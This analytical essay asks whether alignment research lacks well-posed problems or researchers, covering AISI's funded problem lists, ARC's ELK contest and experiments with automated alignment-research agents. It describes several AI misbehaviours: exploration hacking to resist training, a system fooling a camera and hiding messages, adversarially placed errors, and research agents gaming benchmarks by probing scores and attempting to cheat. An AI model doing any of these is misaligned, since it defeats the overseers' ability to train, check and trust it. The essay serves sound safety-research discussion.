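Working on a problem before publishing it also makes it easier for a stranger to pick up. That bears on premise 4, which holds that a new formulation doesn't increase the number of people working. To reject the premise, someone has to show four things about outside researchers, meaning people with relevant skills who have no settled plan to work on alignment:

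- They notice the problem.
- They work on it.
- They would not have come to alignment anyway.
- Their results bear on the worry behind the problem.

The losses at each stage multiply. Suppose 2,000 mathematicians hear of a conjecture and 1% of them try it. If half of those 20 were already moving into alignment, and half of the rest prove something that makes no difference to the original worry, five people are left. If each spends a month on it, the field gains about 0.4 person-years. If each stays for two years, it gains ten. In the backlog model, a formulation that takes a year to write needs to bring in about one person-year in the worst case, so whether it is worth writing in this example depends on how long people stay.

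### A plan to recruit with problems

UK AISI has made the most deliberate attempt to attract researchers with precise problems. In May 2025 its alignment team published a plan based on *safety cases*, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The team sketches the safety case that a company using a proposed alignment method would have to make. The sketch has gaps where the necessary proofs or experiments don't exist yet. The team wants to restate many of those gaps as well-defined problems in established fields, such as complexity theory, and pay people in those fields to solve them.

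In its first sketch, a company that trained a system by debate would have to defend four claims: that the game rewards correct answers when the players are good at it, that training has made them good at it, that the system will behave similarly once in use, and that being right most of the time is safe enough.

It is hard to show that training has made the players good, because a model could keep training from changing it by not trying out behaviour that training would reward. Alignment researchers call this *exploration hacking*. Pfau, a member of the team, suggested in *Scaling Alignment Research via Safety Cases* that part of this problem be treated as a search problem. Given a model that behaves well on some range of inputs, the task is to find a nearby input on which it would behave badly. Someone who studies the inside of networks can work on that search without explaining the whole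 network, and debate researchers can meanwhile assume that somebody else will solve it.

The team treats human error in a similar way. Everyone agrees that human debate judges will sometimes make systematic errors, but a complexity theorist can't do much with that. In AISI's version, people answer a small, unknown fraction of questions wrongly, and the task is to design a debate that reports uncertainty whenever those errors could change the verdict. A theorist can at least start on this problem without knowing any psychology.

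Pfau hopes that precise problem statements will let the field "take many shots" at each problem in parallel. This would avoid the problem Soares observed, that good alignment researchers don't stack, because newcomers would not need to share a vision of the whole subject.

But the team also concedes premise 1. It thinks there are already so many problems that the number of theorists in alignment "could grow by an order of magnitude studying solely existing problems". Its members still spend much of their time writing problems because those problems are meant to recruit researchers. If existing problems could occupy ten times as many theorists, another one is worth writing mainly for the theorist it brings in.

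UK AISI also says that many of the problems on its own list "are not concrete enough to work on yet". One is to define honesty formally, which is itself a problem of formulation. Another is whether a certain proof about debate would still work with less accurate probability estimates from one of the players. That question is precise, but the proof was still unpublished, so an outsider couldn't have started on it. So far fewer than ten times the existing number of theorists could have begun work that week.

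Aaronson's experience supports the same conclusion. He and Dunbar adapted ARC's no-coincidence conjecture to neural networks, and he now has a theory group working on alignment. In December 2025, seven months after AISI published its list, he publicly asked for problems as well as people. If the backlog had been as usable as AISI's estimate suggests, a well-known complexity theorist should not have needed to ask, though he may only have wanted better problems than the ones he had. Either way, a particular specialist can lack suitable problems even when there is a surplus of problems in general.

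Aaronson's case also shows how easy it is to overcount recruits. The conjecture led him to co-write a paper, but he had already spent two years working on AI safety at OpenAI, so the conjecture didn't bring him into the field.

### Why a few outsiders might be enough

Geoffrey Irving, AISI's chief scientist, argued that the institute's plan would be worth pursuing even with few recruits if some of them had very good ideas. He was speaking on 28 October 2025 at a conference that AISI organised with the research organisation FAR.AI. Lau wrote up the talk in *Bringing More Expertise to Bear on Alignment*.

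Irving estimated that people have spent a few thousand person-years on alignment so far, mostly on a handful of approaches. He pointed to theoretical computer science, where a single idea has often made an apparently impossible problem easy. Public-key cryptography, which lets strangers communicate securely, depends on the idea that some mathematical operations are easy to perform and hard to reverse. He thinks a new angle is more likely to transform alignment than to transform a mature field, because people have approached alignment from so few angles.

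The historical examples are weak evidence, because Irving picked them knowing how they had turned out. Theoretical computer science also has problems, such as P versus NP, that decades of new ideas have not solved. His point that few angles have been tried is stronger. A new approach is less likely to repeat an earlier one in a field that has tried five than in a field that has tried five hundred. But this supports recruiting people from disciplines that alignment lacks, not more people from those it already has. Irving also thought that one new idea probably wouldn't be enough and that all the bets might fail, though he would count good evidence that alignment is fundamentally hard as a useful result.

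He said that scientists like well-posed problems, and that the shortage may now be of outsiders who know the important ones and how their own tools connect to them. He therefore advised alignment researchers to write their problems down concretely, in the language of each discipline, and to say what each formalisation captures and what it misses.

Most of this is advice to restate problems, and restatements make a count of the backlog misleading. A worry about AI systems colluding might need one statement for economists and another for cryptographers. Someone counting problems would treat the second statement as a duplicate, even though it would be the first version a cryptographer could use. So premise 1 and Irving's advice can both be right.

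Some of the most important questions are not ready to be posed as precise problems. Irving contrasted two possible worlds. In "Adversaria", capable systems find and exploit any gap between what people specified and what they meant, so a method has to work even in the worst case. In "Basinland", training tends to pull a model towards good behaviour once it is close enough, and several partial solutions can add up. Lau's write-up lists a few questions that might tell the two apart, such as which kinds of training produce robust alignment. According to the write-up, these may still be too blunt for an answer to settle which world we are in, and sharpening them is valuable work in itself. An outsider would have to learn a lot about alignment before starting that work.

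### Eight hundred applications

AISI tried its plan on a large scale with the Alignment Project, a fund it launched in July 2025 with governments, companies and charities. The call for applications, UK AISI's *The Alignment Project*, said that solving alignment would need experts from many fields "who may have never considered this topic before".

UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. AISI shortlisted 101 and funded 60. The UK government's February 2026 press release, *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*, put the fund at £27 million and the grantees in eight countries. The drop from 42 countries to eight may reflect where strong applicants work, but it also means that much of the project's reach was in applications that were not funded.

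These numbers are good evidence that people noticed. Applications probably outnumbered the people working full-time on technical AI safety, using the lower estimate of 600. The numbers also suggest that at least some applicants were ready to work, since applying for a grant takes effort and only about one in thirteen succeeded.

AISI did not say in its announcement how many of the grantees were new to alignment. It said the 60 projects cover fields such as mathematics, economics and cognitive science, but a mathematician may already have worked on alignment for years. AISI judged the first-stage applications on relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability and the team's ability. None of these criteria measures whether the applicants would have done the work anyway, and a team with a record in alignment will tend to do better on relevance and ability.

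The three projects that AISI chose to describe are a mixed group:

- LawZero, a non-profit that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio founded to build safe AI, is developing a system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them. It would have worked on alignment without the grant.
- The economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT are applying the theory of incentives and information to AI systems. One of their questions is what changes when designers can make a system forget, which they can't do with people.
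- Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli of Stanford are testing a training algorithm whose behaviour follows a known probability distribution, in the hope of predicting and steering what a model learns.

The last two look much more like recruitment, but Silverstein had already developed the training algorithm with a colleague, and the grant pays to test it at a useful scale and see whether it helps with alignment. How much the field gained depends on what they would have done with the algorithm without the grant. If they would have run nearly the same tests to make training faster, the grant added a few experiments and a different introduction to the paper. It added most of a project if they would have moved on to something else.

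A professor who takes up an alignment problem also brings students and can supervise them, which a count of person-years leaves out. Employers told MATS that they lacked supervisors, so ten professors may be worth considerably more to the field than ten talented graduates. These professors may not be able to supervise every part of the work, though. An economist can check a student's proof about incentives but may not know whether the result would matter for a real AI system.

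### Money or problems

The fund offered applicants problems and money at the same time. Grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million, plus computing power. The fund launched with £15 million, more than the estimated amount that Open Philanthropy, then the largest charitable funder of this work, had spent on technical alignment and oversight projects in the previous year. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* put that amount at about $12 million.

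The £27 million might have attracted 800 applications without a list of problems, because academics spend much of their time looking for grants and are good at describing their work in a funder's terms. In that case, the list mattered only as far as it changed who applied or what they proposed.

Myers (2020), in *The Elasticity of Science*, used NIH grant data to estimate how scientists respond when the agency offers money for particular topics. Getting a scientist to change direction even slightly took a large amount of funding. But more productive scientists tended to pursue the targeted grants, and Myers thought this might more than make up for the extra cost.

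If the same is true of the researchers AISI wants, a funder who only announces money for alignment will mostly hear from people whose work is already close to it, or who can make it sound close. Precise problems could change that by reducing how much other researchers have to learn first. A complexity theorist who reads that alignment is important would have to retrain before she could contribute, but she could work on a conjecture about circuits with the methods she already has, and the move would take a few months of her time. A fund should therefore get more new researchers for each pound if someone has first restated the problems in terms those researchers can work with. Myers didn't test that, and medical researchers may be harder to move than theorists, who have no laboratory to refit.

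UK AISI may have the data to test whether precise problems attract new researchers. Its list of research questions for applicants, *Our priority research areas*, is organised by discipline, and some disciplines have far more detailed problems than others. AISI says much of this variation comes from what its staff and collaborators happened to have worked on, which makes it close to a natural experiment. If precise problems do attract people, the disciplines with detailed lists should have produced more applications from newcomers, relative to their size, than those with only a paragraph or two. The comparison wouldn't be perfect, since AISI's staff also know more people in the disciplines they wrote most about.

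A short survey of the unsuccessful applicants would be just as informative. About 740 teams proposed an alignment project and didn't get the money. If the problems had caught their interest, some of them should be working on a smaller version now, and the survey would show how many. If almost none are, the money was the main attraction.

The large fund behind the problems is no longer taking applications, which has created an unplanned third test of whether the problems attract researchers by themselves. In February 2026 the government promised a second funding round for that summer, and in March AISI still expected one, according to its website. By August, UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* page said that applications were closed and that a similar programme was unlikely in 2026, although the institute expected to offer other academic grants. The problems are still public, so papers on them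 from people without a grant would be the clearest sign that the problems can attract researchers without the money.

The first round suggests that money was scarcer than willing people. AISI turned down 41 of the 101 proposals it had judged good enough to develop in full. Some presumably had serious faults, but probably not all 41. This partly supports the objection, since people with an idea and a plan lacked the money to carry it out. But many of them may not have been seeking funding for such work before AISI published its call.

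### A contest with a diamond in it

ARC ran an earlier and much cheaper test in January and February 2022, using a problem that *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) had just stated. In its example, an AI system guards a diamond and can predict what the security camera will show, but some of its plans would fool the camera so that the diamond appears safe after a thief has taken it. The problem, known as ELK, is to train the system to report what it knows has happened, when people can check its answers only in cases they understand themselves.

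The problem is hard because two very different rules fit the training data equally well. One is to tell the truth, and the other is to say whatever a person watching the camera would believe. They give the same answers in every case that people can check but different answers in the cases that matter.

ARC ran the contest as a game in which an entrant proposed a way of training the system and ARC looked for a possible world where that method would fail. ARC's *Prizes for ELK proposals* offered $5,000 for any proposal that survived all the counterexamples published so far, and a very promising new one could win $50,000. The problem was not fully well posed, since ARC warned that its rules weren't completely precise and that it would use its discretion. But entrants could see examples of moves and replies, email a rough idea for comment, and ask questions, which ARC encouraged them not to be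 embarrassed about.

ARC's *ELK First Round Contest Winners* reports that ARC judged 30 proposals from 25 people in the first round and paid out $70,000. It names seven winners but gives the number as eight, apparently because it counts Jacob Hilton twice. ARC had received 197 proposals by the end of the contest. According to its *ELK prize results*, it awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000 each, for a total of $274,000.

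The number and quality of the proposals surprised ARC, and a few contained tricks or counterexamples that it hadn't seen. Most of them explored approaches ARC had already considered, and the proposals were more similar to one another than it had expected. ARC sorted the successful proposals into six families, and 16 of the 29 entries it lists belong to one family.

Those 16 all wanted to reward the system for giving answers that a second AI system finds useful, on the theory that the truth is more useful than a guess at what people believe. ARC first replied that the system could pass information to the second one through the wording of its answers, whether or not the answers were true. Entrants fixed this by restricting the wording and requiring the answers to be consistent. ARC then replied that the system could hide its message in claims nobody can check, such as claims about events on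 the dark side of the moon. Removing irrelevant questions like these doesn't help much, because tampering always leaves some facts that no observation can settle.

Sam Marks won $20,000 in the first round for a different idea, that training could perhaps penalise sudden changes of answer. In his hypothetical series of thefts, the thief puts a fake picture in front of the camera faster each time, until it goes up between two frames. The last theft that the camera catches is almost identical to the first that it misses. A truthful system would give nearly the same answer about both, while one that imitates a human viewer would suddenly switch from "stolen" to "safe". ARC's counterexample was a system that stores its knowledge as something like sentences, where adding the word "not" barely changes the system's internal state but reverses the meaning.

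Outsiders could evidently play this game, but they took a long time to reach the point where insiders started. Holden Karnofsky, a philanthropist on ARC's board with almost no formal technical education, spent 20 to 30 hours on it. His proposals would have won $15,000 if board members had been eligible. He didn't think they were real progress on alignment, but he had achieved his aim of understanding the problem well enough to quibble with the details. An ARC researcher thought that a technically trained newcomer who managed a decent proposal in about 30 hours might be well suited to alignment research, and guessed that many existing researchers would need less than an hour.

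If Karnofsky's hours were typical and the ratio of proposals to people stayed the same as in the first round, about 160 people spent a total of about 4,000 hours on the contest, or two years of full-time work. The contest's $274,000 works out to more than $130,000 per person-year, roughly what a salaried researcher might cost. The salaried researcher would probably have produced more new ideas, because the 160 people each had to learn the problem and mostly found the same answers.

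The contest was therefore poor value as a source of research, but Karnofsky (2022), in *Consider trying the ELK contest (I am)*, said it existed mostly to find researchers ARC might hire. He said ARC feared that good candidates were ruling themselves out because they thought they lacked the experience. One machine learning engineer came up with two strategies in his first two hours and hesitated to submit them because they had seemed too easy to find. Working on a problem lets such people discover that they can contribute, and gives an employer a sample of their work, which is more informative than a CV.

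It is unclear whether the contest brought anyone new into alignment. Hilton later joined ARC, as ARC had hoped winners would, but at the time of the contest he worked at OpenAI and had already co-written a test of whether language models answer truthfully. Several other winners were established alignment researchers, including Victoria Krakovna of DeepMind and Abram Demski of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Marks, who was studying for a doctorate in mathematics, and Adam Jermyn, an astrophysicist, are more plausible recruits, and both later went to work at Anthropic. The contest may have had little to do with that, since both were already interested enough in alignment to enter, and ARC advertised mainly on forums whose readers already cared about the subject.

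Even one recruit would probably have justified the work of making the problem accessible. A co-author of the original report from outside ARC spent about 100 hours on it, mainly to help a wider audience follow it. By the estimate above, outsiders then put in about 40 hours for each one of hers. Judging the entries was a greater burden. ARC had only two researchers, Christiano and Xu, to assess 197 proposals. They admitted that their standards had shifted between the two halves of the contest and that they had no time to go back and correct mistakes. A larger contest would therefore have taken more time from the people the field could least spare. A contest can avoid this if a computer can check the answers, as in ARC's later one on estimating a network's average output.

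In 2022, Karnofsky saw a shortage of such problems. He wrote that a lot of money and talent was "looking for a way to help" but was hard to use without more clarity about what kind of well-scoped research would be useful. AISI says there are many more well-defined problems now.

### Strangers who solve other people's problems

ELK drew many entrants who thought alike, but a better-documented case from industrial science suggests that outsiders are most useful when they think differently. In *Marginality and Problem-Solving Effectiveness in Broadcast Search*, Jeppesen and Lakhani (2010) studied 166 problems that the laboratories of large companies had posted for anyone to solve. More than 12,000 scientists took part, and the judges didn't know who had sent in each solution. Solvers whose expertise was further from the problem's field were more likely to win, and women, whom Jeppesen and Lakhani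 describe as further from the scientific establishment, did better than men.

This result is encouraging for recruiting with problems, and it fits Irving's claim that people from unfamiliar disciplines may see what alignment researchers have missed. However, it covers only people who chose to enter. A physicist who tries a chemistry problem has probably recognised something in it that she knows how to do, and most physicists would have passed over it. A funder should therefore show the problem to as many people in distant fields as possible and let them decide whether to try it, rather than pay people from those fields at random. The problem has to be stated so that they can understand it without knowing the field it came from.

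It is compatible with Myers, even though people far from a field are the best solvers and cost the most to move, because a posted problem doesn't require anyone to move. A solver can spend a few weeks on it, collect the prize and go back to her own work. That is fine for a company that needs one chemical process, but alignment would gain much less if the value of recruits depends on their staying for years.

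The companies also knew what they wanted and could test a solution. An alignment researcher can do the same with a conjecture, but she will rarely know in advance that an answer would solve her actual problem.

### Solving the problem and missing the worry

An outsider can work on a precise statement without knowing where it came from. That is her advantage, but it is also the main risk, because she has no reason to notice if the statement no longer captures the worry behind it. ARC's researchers could tell that their principle about random graphs was beside the point because they remembered what they had wanted it for. An outsider who had only the statement might have kept extending it.

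AISI's own agenda contains a more serious example. Its team hopes for proofs that a training method, given enough data and computing power, will produce a system that is right in all but a small fraction ε of cases. Learning theorists know how to prove results like this, and they usually treat the errors as random. If ε is one in 10,000, a system that answers a million questions will get about 100 wrong. Random errors would fall mostly on unimportant questions. But a capable system trying to cause harm could save its 100 errors for the questions where a wrong answer does the most damage, and the theorem would still be true.

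The theorem would be progress in Irving's Basinland, but in Adversaria it could do harm by giving people confidence in a system they shouldn't trust. Irving doesn't know which one we live in, so an outsider can't be expected to know either. But she can state which one her result assumes, if somebody has told her that the distinction matters.

A commenter on AISI's agenda raised a related doubt about systematic human error. He argued that nearly all human mistakes have a cause if examined closely enough, so a definition of systematic error that covered them all would have to cover most of the alignment problem. He thought that was too much to formalise first and apply afterwards. AISI replied that its version still needs a big assumption, but a weaker one than the usual assumption that human errors are unbiased. A theorist could therefore solve AISI's version completely even if people's actual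 errors break that assumption.

Academic incentives make this worse. A theorist can publish a proof whether or not it helps with alignment, and her colleagues will judge it as complexity theory. She will also be tempted to choose the variant she can prove. UK AISI warns that this already happens in the field, where people drift towards problems that are theoretically appealing or easy to study by experiment because it is hard to tell which problems are most critical. Hiring more people from outside could repeat this pattern and produce more theorems that don't help with alignment.

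Irving's advice to publish what a formalisation misses would help, and following it takes only a paragraph. It won't reveal drift that the problem's author hasn't noticed, so somebody who understands the worry has to keep talking to the person solving the problem. The Alignment Project offers its grantees an experienced alignment researcher to discuss ideas with throughout. At two hours a week for each of 60 projects, this would take three such researchers working full-time.

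## What changes when AI systems do the execution

Every estimate so far has assumed that people do the research. During 2026 AI systems took over a growing share of it, and some people built those systems because they accept the objection. Wen, Qiu and colleagues write in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, on Anthropic's alignment blog, that the field has "far more exciting research directions than researchers to work on them". They built AI agents to relieve the shortage. After watching the agents work, they concluded that the bottleneck was moving from proposing and carrying out ideas to designing the tests used to score them.

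If they are right, execution is becoming less scarce, which weakens the objection. But that doesn't necessarily make good problems scarce, because the same AI systems might formulate them too.

### Four kinds of research work

David Africa of the UK AI Security Institute expects formulation to become the scarce input. In *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?* (March 2026), he lists five properties that determine how soon AI automates a research task: how easily someone can check the output, how well specified the task is, how quickly feedback arrives, how much training data exists for it, and how many fields it combines. These properties tend to correlate, so he sorts tasks into four categories.

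| Category | Example from alignment | Forecast in March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Specified execution | Running a standard set of tests on a new model | Almost full automation within 6–12 months |
| Open-ended work within a field | Designing a new test for a particular ability | Roughly week-long empirical tasks by mid-2027, if the recent trend holds |
| Formalisation | Defining "deceptive alignment" precisely enough to test for it | Perhaps a twofold improvement, with no step change within 18 months |
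| Strategic judgement | Deciding which directions the field should pursue | Probably the last to go |

Africa considers formalisation, the step from a loose question to a well-posed problem, the main bottleneck on his team's research. He thinks AI can suggest twenty ways to formalise a worry, but a person still has to decide which one captures it. He reports that the team explicitly says in three of its five agendas that it hasn't found the right crisp questions. He therefore advises funders to stop paying for the execution of already specified work and to support people who are good at choosing directions. Employers similarly told MATS that they expected connectors to become more valuable.

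Africa's evidence is weakest for formalisation, the most important part of his claim. Under "quantitative evidence" for it, he wrote "Thin!" and asked readers whether a good benchmark existed. The count of three out of five comes from one team whose main job is strategic judgement, and such a team is likely to notice a shortage of good questions before a shortage of engineers. The count is also compatible with a surplus of problems elsewhere in the field. In his notes from conversations, Africa cites the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt both for the view that smart executors are a key labour bottleneck and for the view that the primary bottleneck is a lack of taste about what to pursue.

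Suppose a researcher spends 20 days making a question precise and 80 days on execution. If agents make execution ten times faster, the project takes 28 days, 20 of them spent on formulation. Another tenfold speed-up in execution would save only about 7 more days, while halving the formulation time would save 10. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) predicts the same shift in the company's own work, where the tasks hardest to automate will take up more of researchers' effort and become the important bottlenecks. But how much agents shorten the 80 days depends on the problem.

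### Ten failures with a score

Agents do best on problems that come with a score. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) gave agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 ten known ways in which language models misbehave, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with users instead of telling them the truth) and giving in to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards). Five agents worked on each failure in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the literature, proposed a way of training a small model, trained it for about half an hour, received a score and tried again.

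Chen and colleagues scored each method by the share of the gap it closed between the untrained model and a perfect result, taking the geometric mean over three to five benchmarks. A method that closed 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on a third therefore scored zero. They also rejected any method that made the model significantly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

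The agents made progress on all ten failures, closing between 26% and 96% of the gap according to Anthropic's summary. The leading method for each failure also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods the team selected for further tests worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

But people had supplied the problems. Chen and colleagues chose the ten failures, defined the behaviour to penalise in each, validated the benchmarks, picked the models and wrote the rules. Many of the benchmarks came from earlier researchers, who had already turned worries such as "models might deceive us" into numerical measures. The specification also affected whether a solution was useful. When agents worked against only one benchmark, their improvements didn't generalise. The study first appeared as *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. Its later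 title drops "reliably" and adds "well-characterized", which describes the result better.

The study also compared the agents with 28 people, each of whom had worked on technical AI safety for at least a year and had written a paper on at least one of the failures. Each person had up to eight hours to devise a method. They submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the failures, and Chen and colleagues implemented and scored them. For each of the seven, the agents found a method that beat the best human idea, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching.

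Anthropic doesn't treat this as a direct comparison, because the agents could see a score and revise their ideas, while the researchers couldn't. The agents' result is also the best of roughly 150 scored methods, some of which were bound to score well by luck. Anthropic's comparison on deception makes the human proposals look worse than they were, because it sets the agents' 85% against the average of six human proposals, which was 20%. The agents' best method did only 20% better than the best human one.

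The study is better evidence that looking for solutions is cheap once somebody has specified a problem this well. An agent costs about $4 an hour in model usage fees, so five agents working for 48 hours cost about $960, not counting the graphics processors. A single human idea could cost $1,200, because the researchers earned $150 an hour.

### Whether agents need a human to point the way

Chen and colleagues also tested whether the agents do better when they start from a human idea. Thirty runs that began with a researcher's idea did about as well as thirty in which the agents chose their own. All the agents had read the same survey of the literature, much of it written by people, so the comparison tests who should choose the first direction, not whether human ideas matter.

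Wen and colleagues had found the opposite in their earlier experiment. Their agents had to train a strong model using only a weaker model's answers, which stands in for people supervising systems smarter than themselves. On a scale where 0 is no better than the weak model and 1 is as good as training on correct answers, two of the researchers reached 0.23 after a week of tuning existing methods. Nine agents reached 0.97 in five days, for about $18,000 in total. The researchers had given each of these agents a different, deliberately vague direction. Another nine agents without directions progressed more slowly and ended with a lower score, because they concentrated on a few approaches.

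Each condition had only one team, so the difference could be due to chance. A vague direction also leaves an agent more room than a specific idea does, and Wen and colleagues found during development that specific ideas Claude wrote in advance worked much worse. Both experiments varied only the choice of solution. They show that agents may not need much help deciding how to attack a problem, but they did not test whether agents can decide which problem to attack.

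The agents exposed faults in the problem they were given. Wen and colleagues had put substantial effort into making their tests hard to cheat, but in the mathematics version, an agent noticed that the most common answer to each question was often right, so it could score well while ignoring the weak model. Agents also worked out some of the hidden answers by changing one prediction at a time and watching the score. The team had not predicted any of these tricks. When they tried one of the best methods on a production model, the gain was too small to distinguish from noise, though they suspect their implementation was partly to blame.

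ARC's researchers had to discover for themselves that sampling was a shortcut through their first circuit problem. A researcher with cheap agents can set them to work on a draft problem and may learn within days how it goes wrong. Such agents therefore make part of formulation easier too, at least when a computer can score the attempts. They also raise the standard a problem has to meet. Chen and colleagues' agents submitted 1,601 methods, and monitoring caught 39 attempts to cheat. A benchmark that was good enough for a few graduate students may not be reliable with that many submissions.

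### Two questions without a score

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave the same model, Claude Opus 4.8, questions that had no score. The questions were central to two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One question was about the structure and controllability of the personas that language models adopt. The other was how to detect changes in the data reaching a certain kind of model. The original authors wrote the questions without hinting at promising approaches. Each agent then had six days, $3,000 worth of model use and time on graphics processors to produce a paper, which the original authors graded as they would a conference submission.

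They rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering without human help, including repairing broken computing environments and running hundreds of experiments. Their first hypotheses were reasonable and resembled the original authors' early ideas, but the agents went wrong after their first bad results. The personas agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five hours. The other agent discarded six approaches within 14 hours, mostly after tests on artificial data, and then argued that no such detector could exist. AI reviewers pointed out many of the faults that the human experts later found, and the agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. Both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

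Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that an AI system had written what they were reading. Africa was one of the graders, so the study isn't an independent check on his forecasts. Some of the study's leaders also disclose that they are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace. Still, a second attempt at the detection question with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and different software failed in similar ways. Newer models might do better, and Kirgis and colleagues plan to test some of them.

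These failures complicate Africa's claim about the bottleneck. Experts had already chosen and stated the question, but the agents lacked the judgement to see which experiment would settle it and when to start again. That judgement is part of execution under the objection's definition, so the objection still largely holds for open-ended questions. Skilled execution is still scarce there, and posing another such question would add to a backlog that agents can't yet reduce.

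The same model succeeded on ten problems out of ten in one study and failed on two out of two in the other. The tasks differed in many ways, but the feedback probably explains an important part of the gap. In the first study, an agent with a poor method for reducing deception got a low score and tried something else, while in the second, an agent with a poor paper got a critical review and rewrote its claims. If so, someone who finds a trustworthy way to score answers to an open question lets AI agents do, for a few dollars an hour, work that would otherwise need a skilled researcher. For a person who can do this, a year spent formulating problems now looks better than a year spent on execution.

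### Seven months into the forecasts

Africa's forecast period for the near-full automation of specified work runs from September 2026 to March 2027. The engineering in Kirgis and colleagues' study is in line with this forecast, but OpenAI's figures are more mixed. Before June 2026, OpenAI's agents ran for less time in total than its research staff worked. By mid-August, they ran for 3.1 workdays per workday of human labour. But more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. Specified work at OpenAI is not yet close to fully automatic, although Africa's forecast period has five months left.

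OpenAI states that people still set its research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system. High-level planning makes up a minimal share of what its agents write. Africa would have predicted this, but it is weak evidence that AI couldn't make these decisions. A company may reserve them for people for safety reasons, and a decision about what to work on next takes few words even when months of work depend on it.

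Africa's forecast for formalisation runs until September 2027. None of these studies tests it, because people supplied the problem in every one. A test would not be hard to design. Researchers and agents could each write a well-posed problem from the same vague worry, and specialists who didn't know who had written which could look for flaws in them. The specialists would also have to judge whether a correct answer would help address the worry, which Africa thinks AI can't yet do.

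### Could AI write the problems too?

He isn't certain of this. He acknowledges that research taste may just be reasoning and search, in which case models could acquire it suddenly. He also reports one person's guess, which he calls highly speculative, that by the end of 2026 people's views on research might be no better than AI's. Wen and colleagues question whether automated research needs taste at all. They suggest that if only the final results count, trying many different directions may work as well as choosing the right one.

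Having AI systems make many attempts works when a score shows which ones succeeded. Problem statements have no such score, and someone has to decide whether a problem is worth working on before the results come in.

In the backlog model with exponential values, 1,000 problems and 100 people, one person was worth 23 formulations. If agents quadruple execution and the number of problems stays the same, that figure falls to about 2, so formulation becomes far more valuable relative to labour. If AI also doubles the number of problems, without changing their average quality, the figure is 8. If it quadruples them, the figure returns to 23. Formulation therefore becomes scarcer only if it speeds up less than execution does. If Africa's guess of a twofold improvement in formalisation is right, formulation will become scarcer, but by less than the growth in execution alone would suggest.

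These figures hold only if people can rank 4,000 problems as accurately as they ranked 1,000. That is doubtful because experts overrated model-written ideas until somebody carried them out. AI-written problems may also be less varied than their number suggests. In Chen and colleagues' study, 98% of the agents' methods for reducing sycophancy relied on one technique from the literature. When the team made two agents discard anything that an AI judge rated unoriginal, the agents produced more novel methods, but one method did much better in a later behavioural test and the other did worse.

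Someone who expects AI to write good research problems soon should discount the value of writing her own, since similar ones would probably be written without her. But she should discount even more the value of running a specified experiment that an agent could run next month. She may do best to spend her time on work that neither agents nor a longer list of problems can replace, such as choosing one of fifty generated formulations and explaining why the other forty-nine miss the point.

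### Who can judge the results

In a 2025 essay on automating alignment research, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes evaluating the work as a potentially fundamental barrier. He distinguishes three kinds of research by how people evaluate them. In "number go up" research, a metric shows whether a method worked. Normal science has no single metric, but experiments and predictions correct mistakes over time. In conceptual research, people can only think about a claim and argue over it. Carlsmith puts making alignment concepts more formal and working out how a system could become dangerous in this last category. Chen and colleagues' ten failures are of the "number go up" kind, and Kirgis and colleagues' two questions are closer to normal science.

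People have a poor record of evaluating conceptual work, as long-running disagreements in philosophy and politics show, and alignment researchers disagree about which existing alignment research is good. If Carlsmith is right, AI could produce thousands of formulations without helping much, because nobody could tell which to trust. A mathematical statement like ARC's is only a partial exception, because formal checks can't show whether it captures the original worry.

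Even so, his essay isn't an argument for spending the next year on formulation. He is cautiously optimistic that the field can build AI systems as good as its best human researchers without major conceptual advances, mainly by doing much more of the kind of empirical work it already does. Those systems could then test ways of checking research, including debate between AI systems, on a scale people can't manage. This would make conceptual work easier to judge, and therefore easier to automate. A researcher who accepts this could reasonably postpone some conceptual problems and spend her year on experiments about how to evaluate research. She would still need some conceptual skill, since an experiment can rest on an unnoticed false assumption.

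In *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, including Irving and Pfau, are less hopeful, even about agents that aren't trying to deceive anyone. They argue that alignment research includes many tasks, such as steering a body of research, that lack clear criteria for success and on which human judgement is systematically wrong. Training agents on human approval would then teach them to make the mistakes that people are least likely to catch. Other sciences have usually corrected such errors by trying again, but an error in alignment research could lead a company to deploy a dangerous system before anyone found the error.

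Combining the evidence from many studies is another of these tasks. Suppose ten tests each have a one in ten chance of missing a dangerous system. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten miss it is one in ten billion. But if all ten depend on the same assumption, and that assumption has a 5% chance of being false, the chance that they all miss it is at least 5%, because none of them works if the assumption is false. Bowkis and colleagues expect shared errors to be a bigger problem with AI researchers than with human ones, because copies of one model share their training and are likely to share blind spots.

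In this example, automated execution could add a hundred more tests of the same kind without reducing the 5%. One test that didn't depend on the assumption, and also missed one system in ten, would reduce it to about 0.5%. A new formulation could therefore be valuable even in a field with a very long backlog, if it leads to evidence with different weaknesses. A researcher persuaded by this argument should look for the assumptions that existing agendas share and try to state a problem that avoids them.

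### Limits that better models don't remove

*Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck*, a position paper at the 2026 machine learning conference ICML, disputes the assumption behind many plans for automated alignment research that this work will speed up as models become more capable. Some forecasters infer from this assumption that most alignment work will happen in a critical period of 6–12 months. The paper argues that structural barriers are the principal bottleneck and that progress depends on building institutional capacity.

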